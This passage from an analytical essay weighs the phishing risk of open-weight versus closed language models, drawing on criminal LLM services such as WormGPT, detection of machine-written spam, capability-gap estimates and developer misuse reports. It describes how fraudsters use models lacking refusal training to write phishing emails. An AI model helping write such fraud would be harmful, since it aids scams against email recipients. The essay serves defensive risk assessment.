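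If that explanation is right, the supply of free web addresses had a much more visible effect on the amount of phishing than the arrival of a capable writing tool. Lukošiūtė and Swanda conclude that writing the email is probably not what limits phishing operations, though they acknowledge that attackers may simply have adopted the tool gradually. The counts are crude evidence for either explanation, because they leave out attacks that nobody noticed or reported, and a stable total could hide a shift from generic messages to more effective ones.

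Defenses that act after a phishing message is written also work regardless of who runs the model. In the tests by Chen and colleagues, mail filters did about equally well on phishing from open-weight and closed models. An employer that requires a second person to approve large payments gets the same protection whichever model wrote the request.

The two sides of this argument are mostly about different kinds of fraudsters. Someone who sends a few messages and can hide the purpose of each request loses little by using a closed service, while someone who sends thousands from the same account is easier to notice and has more reason to want a model that nobody else can monitor. The marginal risk of open weights is therefore probably greatest for large, personalized campaigns, provided that companies with closed models detect them.

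### The capability gap in late 2026

Even if fraudsters prefer open-weight models, those models may be less capable than the best closed ones. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured the gap on an index of general benchmarks by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched each open-weight model's score. On December 3, 2026, the leading open-weight model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, a level Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

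This lag grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi was only 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4. Raschka also notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

The gap between open-weight and frontier models looks larger in cybersecurity. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports that the research group Epoch AI put it at six to seven months in October 2026. The leading open-weight model on that measure was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Zhipu AI. That July, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, had estimated the gap at four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025.

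The measured gap between open and closed models also depends on the benchmark. *How far behind are open models?* compared results on 17 benchmarks and found a gap of roughly four to six months on those with public data, but eight to ten months on those with private data. This may be because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have already seen. If so, scores on public benchmarks make open-weight models look closer to closed ones than they are.

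None of these measures tests phishing, and for phishing a lag of a few months matters less than it may appear. A lag delays misuse only for tasks that closed models have recently learned to do:

| When closed models first did a task well | Open-weight models, 3 to 7 months later |
|---|---|
| June 2024 | September 2024 to January 2025 |
| October 2026 | January to May 2027 |

Short, personalized phishing emails belong in the first row. In an experiment reported in 2024, more than half the recipients clicked on emails written by a closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If the same lag applied to phishing, open-weight models would have reached that level by 2025. A newer model might write somewhat better emails, but a fraudster needs only a model that writes well enough. Beyond that point, the recipient's suspicion, the mail filter and the bank's checks limit how much better writing helps.

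The best open-weight models need much more hardware than most people own. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the best models by a year or less. By that estimate, a fraudster with one good home computer should already be able to run a model that writes as well as the best models of 2024.

The lag may still matter for harder parts of a fraud. In a long conversation, a model has to keep track of what it has claimed, respond to doubts and maintain a false identity for days or weeks. When Meta's researchers had people grade simulated phishing conversations in 2024, none of the models averaged even a moderate score. Automated research on targets also requires a model to search the web, distinguish people with the same name and judge which facts are current. Czybik and colleagues found that ChatGPT built better profiles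 of recipients than their local models did. Closed models may have a lead on these tasks, but nobody has measured how many months it amounts to.

Hacking gives an early indication of what may happen when open-weight models catch up on a harder task. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), writing for Zhipu AI's competitor Anthropic, said that Zhipu had released the model without meaningful safeguards. More than a month after the release, the AI researcher Nathan Lambert saw little public evidence that much had changed. A wave of serious software vulnerabilities came to light that October, and in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) largely kept to his view but said he was nervous about it. He argues that finding a flaw is only one step in a longer attack, much as writing an email is only one step in a fraud.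 A few weeks is too short to settle the question for hacking, and the result might not apply to phishing.

### Criminal services in 2023

The study by Lin and colleagues is now mainly of historical interest, but it is still unusual because the researchers obtained and tested services that criminals were selling. They searched nine underground marketplaces and forums, found 14 commercial services, and managed to try nine of them. With 198 projects from public platforms, they had 212 cases. About 93% offered malicious code, while only 42% offered phishing emails.

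Of the 198 public projects, only two used an open-weight model, and the rest ran on closed models from OpenAI or Anthropic. This is probably because the platforms made popular closed models easy to use, and it is little evidence about criminals who ran models privately.

To compare the emails, the team gave each commercial service five phishing requests, three times each, and scored the answers with the Gunning Fog Index:

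Fog index = 0.4 × (average words per sentence + percentage of long words)

Long words have three or more syllables. An email with 15 words per sentence and 10% long words has an index of 0.4 × (15 + 10) = 10. The team counted an email as readable if it scored 12 or lower, a level most adults can follow. The table covers the seven services whose underlying model the team identified.

| Underlying model | Type | Trained to refuse | Readable emails | Readable and past a spam filter |
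|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Davinci-002 (one service) | Closed | No | 100% | 67% |
| OpenAI Davinci-003 (two services) | Closed | No | 93% and 87% | 27% and 13% |
| Luna AI Llama2 Uncensored (one service) | Open-weight | No | 87% | 13% |
| OpenAI GPT-3.5 (three services) | Closed | Yes | 50%, 13% and 0% | 25%, 0% and 0% |

The service built on an open-weight model produced readable emails about as often as those built on older OpenAI models. The clearest difference is between models with and without refusal training, and those without it include both open-weight and closed models. But the samples are tiny. A rate of 87% means 13 of 15 answers, with a 95% interval of about 62% to 96%, and the true uncertainty is greater because the 15 answers came from only five requests.

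A readable email may still be unconvincing. In a survey, 83 people recognized 78% of the machine-written emails from criminal services as phishing, compared with 69% of phishing emails that predated GPT-3.5. They also wrongly suspected nearly two fifths of the harmless emails. The two sets of phishing emails used different kinds of lure, and participants saw no sender addresses or links, so the survey doesn't isolate the quality of the writing. It still suggests that criminals who paid for these services in 2023 were not getting better phishing emails than they could have written themselves.

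The researchers traced $28,325 in payments to WormGPT, the best-known service, over less than two months, but some buyers may have received nothing. The researchers paid for access themselves and never got it, and others on underground forums reported the same experience. The revenue is therefore evidence that criminals wanted such a tool, but it doesn't establish that they had a working one.

### How much malicious email models write

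In a later study, *Characterizing the Prevalence of LLM-Generated Malicious Emails*, Hao, Tran and colleagues (2025) looked for machine-written text in malicious emails from early 2022 to April 2025, supplied by the security company Barracuda. They estimated that by the end of that period, language models had generated at least 51% of the spam and 14% of the business email compromise, in which a fraudster poses as a colleague or supplier, often to obtain a payment. Spam is a broader category that includes unwanted advertising, so neither figure measures phishing as a whole.

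The main difficulty is that nobody knows for certain whether a person or a model wrote a given email. Barracuda's *Half the spam in your inbox is generated by AI* (2025) assumes that people wrote almost all email sent before ChatGPT's release in November 2022. If a detector flags one of those older emails as machine-written, it is probably wrong, so its false-alarm rate can be estimated from how many of them it flags. Three detection methods all showed a steady rise in machine-written email after the release, and the published estimates come from the most precise one.

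This is much better evidence of actual use than a test of whether models comply. The rise is too large to dismiss as false alarms, unless human writing changed a great deal over the same period. Because the detector also misses some machine-written text, the true shares could be higher. But several things remain invisible to this method:

- It can't identify which model wrote an email, so it provides no evidence on whether criminals prefer open-weight or closed models.
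- It can't tell how much a person contributed. A fraudster may have written the message and used a model only to correct it.
- The data come from one company's customers, and an email that Barracuda never recognized as malicious would not be in them.
- It measures shares of email, not clicks or losses.

The last point matters most for marginal risk. If fraudsters send a million messages a month and models write half of them, the added harm could be nearly zero or very large, depending on whether people would have written that half million anyway and how well their versions would have worked. According to a Columbia Engineering announcement, Hao said that attackers mainly use AI to reduce errors in their emails and have not changed their strategies. If so, much of the 51% may have replaced human writing without increasing the number of attacks, although cleaner messages could still fool more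 people.

The lower share for business email compromise fits the idea that models help least when the fraudster must know a particular workplace. That may change once attackers widely adopt cheap voice cloning, which Asaf Cidon, another of the researchers, expects to make impersonation more effective, according to TechRepublic's *AI Now Creates 51% of Spam*. The data end in April 2025, so they don't show how criminals have used models released in the past year and a half.

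### What developers can report

AI companies can see what their customers ask for, which mail researchers can't. Lukošiūtė and Swanda cite reports by OpenAI from 2024 and Google from 2025, which indicate that criminals and state-backed groups were using models to some extent for phishing and researching victims. Anthropic has also said it banned scammers who tried to use Claude.

Such reports are good evidence that misuse happens, since the company has the requests themselves, but poor evidence of how common it is. A rise in banned accounts could mean more fraud or better detection, and the fraudsters who disguise their purpose best are the least likely to appear. The company also chooses which cases to publish, and it usually doesn't know whether anyone sent the messages or whether a recipient lost money.

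A more basic limitation of developers' reports for comparing open-weight and closed models is that developers cannot see what people do with downloaded weights. If stricter bans push fraudsters toward open-weight models, developers could report fewer cases while the amount of fraud stays the same. Lukošiūtė and Swanda expect some criminal activity to become less visible in this way as open-weight models improve, which they think will make independent security analysts more important.

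### From capability tests to actual risk

Lukošiūtė and Swanda argue more broadly that researchers often treat a model's success on a harmful task as a measure of risk. A risk assessment normally identifies a hazard, estimates how often it will occur and estimates how bad the consequences will be. A capability test identifies the hazard but gives only part of the frequency estimate, because criminals may have no use for what the model can do.

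They suggest that criminals are more likely to adopt a tool if it cuts costs, lets them reach more victims, requires little skill or helps them avoid defenses. Machine-written phishing seems to meet all four conditions, yet in early 2025 they judged that few criminals had adopted it. They expected it to have only a modest effect, because phishing emails are not a new kind of attack and a beginner would still need the rest of the operation.

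Tests that reward convincing emails may measure a skill that some scammers don't want. The security researcher Cormac Herley argued in 2012 that some scammers make their emails obviously suspicious on purpose, so that only the most gullible people reply. His argument fits mass scams better than spear phishing, in which the fraudster has already chosen the target. It also assumes that answering replies takes valuable human time, which would be less true if a model could hold the conversation.

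Lukošiūtė and Swanda's claim about low adoption is now outdated. Hao and colleagues estimate that models wrote half of all spam in April 2025, only a few months after that claim was made. But Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main point still holds, because widespread use doesn't show that total harm has increased.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda accept that their framework is incomplete, but argue that researchers have limited time and need some way to set priorities. Critics could reply that nobody can predict which abilities criminals will adopt, so researchers should test broadly and treat the results as an early warning. For phishing, that warning is largely no longer needed, because it has been clear for years that models can write the emails. Researchers would learn more by testing how this ability changes phishing than by testing the ability again.

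Recommendations for evaluating misuse risk include comparing models with what criminals can already do without AI, reporting costs with the results, and working more closely with security companies that see real attacks. Building on these, researchers could test marginal risk directly by randomly assigning people who run authorized phishing exercises to work without AI, with a closed service as its customers get it, or with an open-weight model, and then comparing the time spent and the clicks per message. Comparing the first group with the other two would show what language models add, and comparing the two AI groups would show what open weights add.

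Researchers could also try to identify which models criminals use. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to identify the model behind a criminal service from its answers, with 87% precision. The classifier chose among only six models and used answers to requests for malicious code, so short emails from any of dozens of models would be much harder to attribute. Even a rough estimate would be useful, because existing figures for machine-written email don't separate open-weight from closed models.
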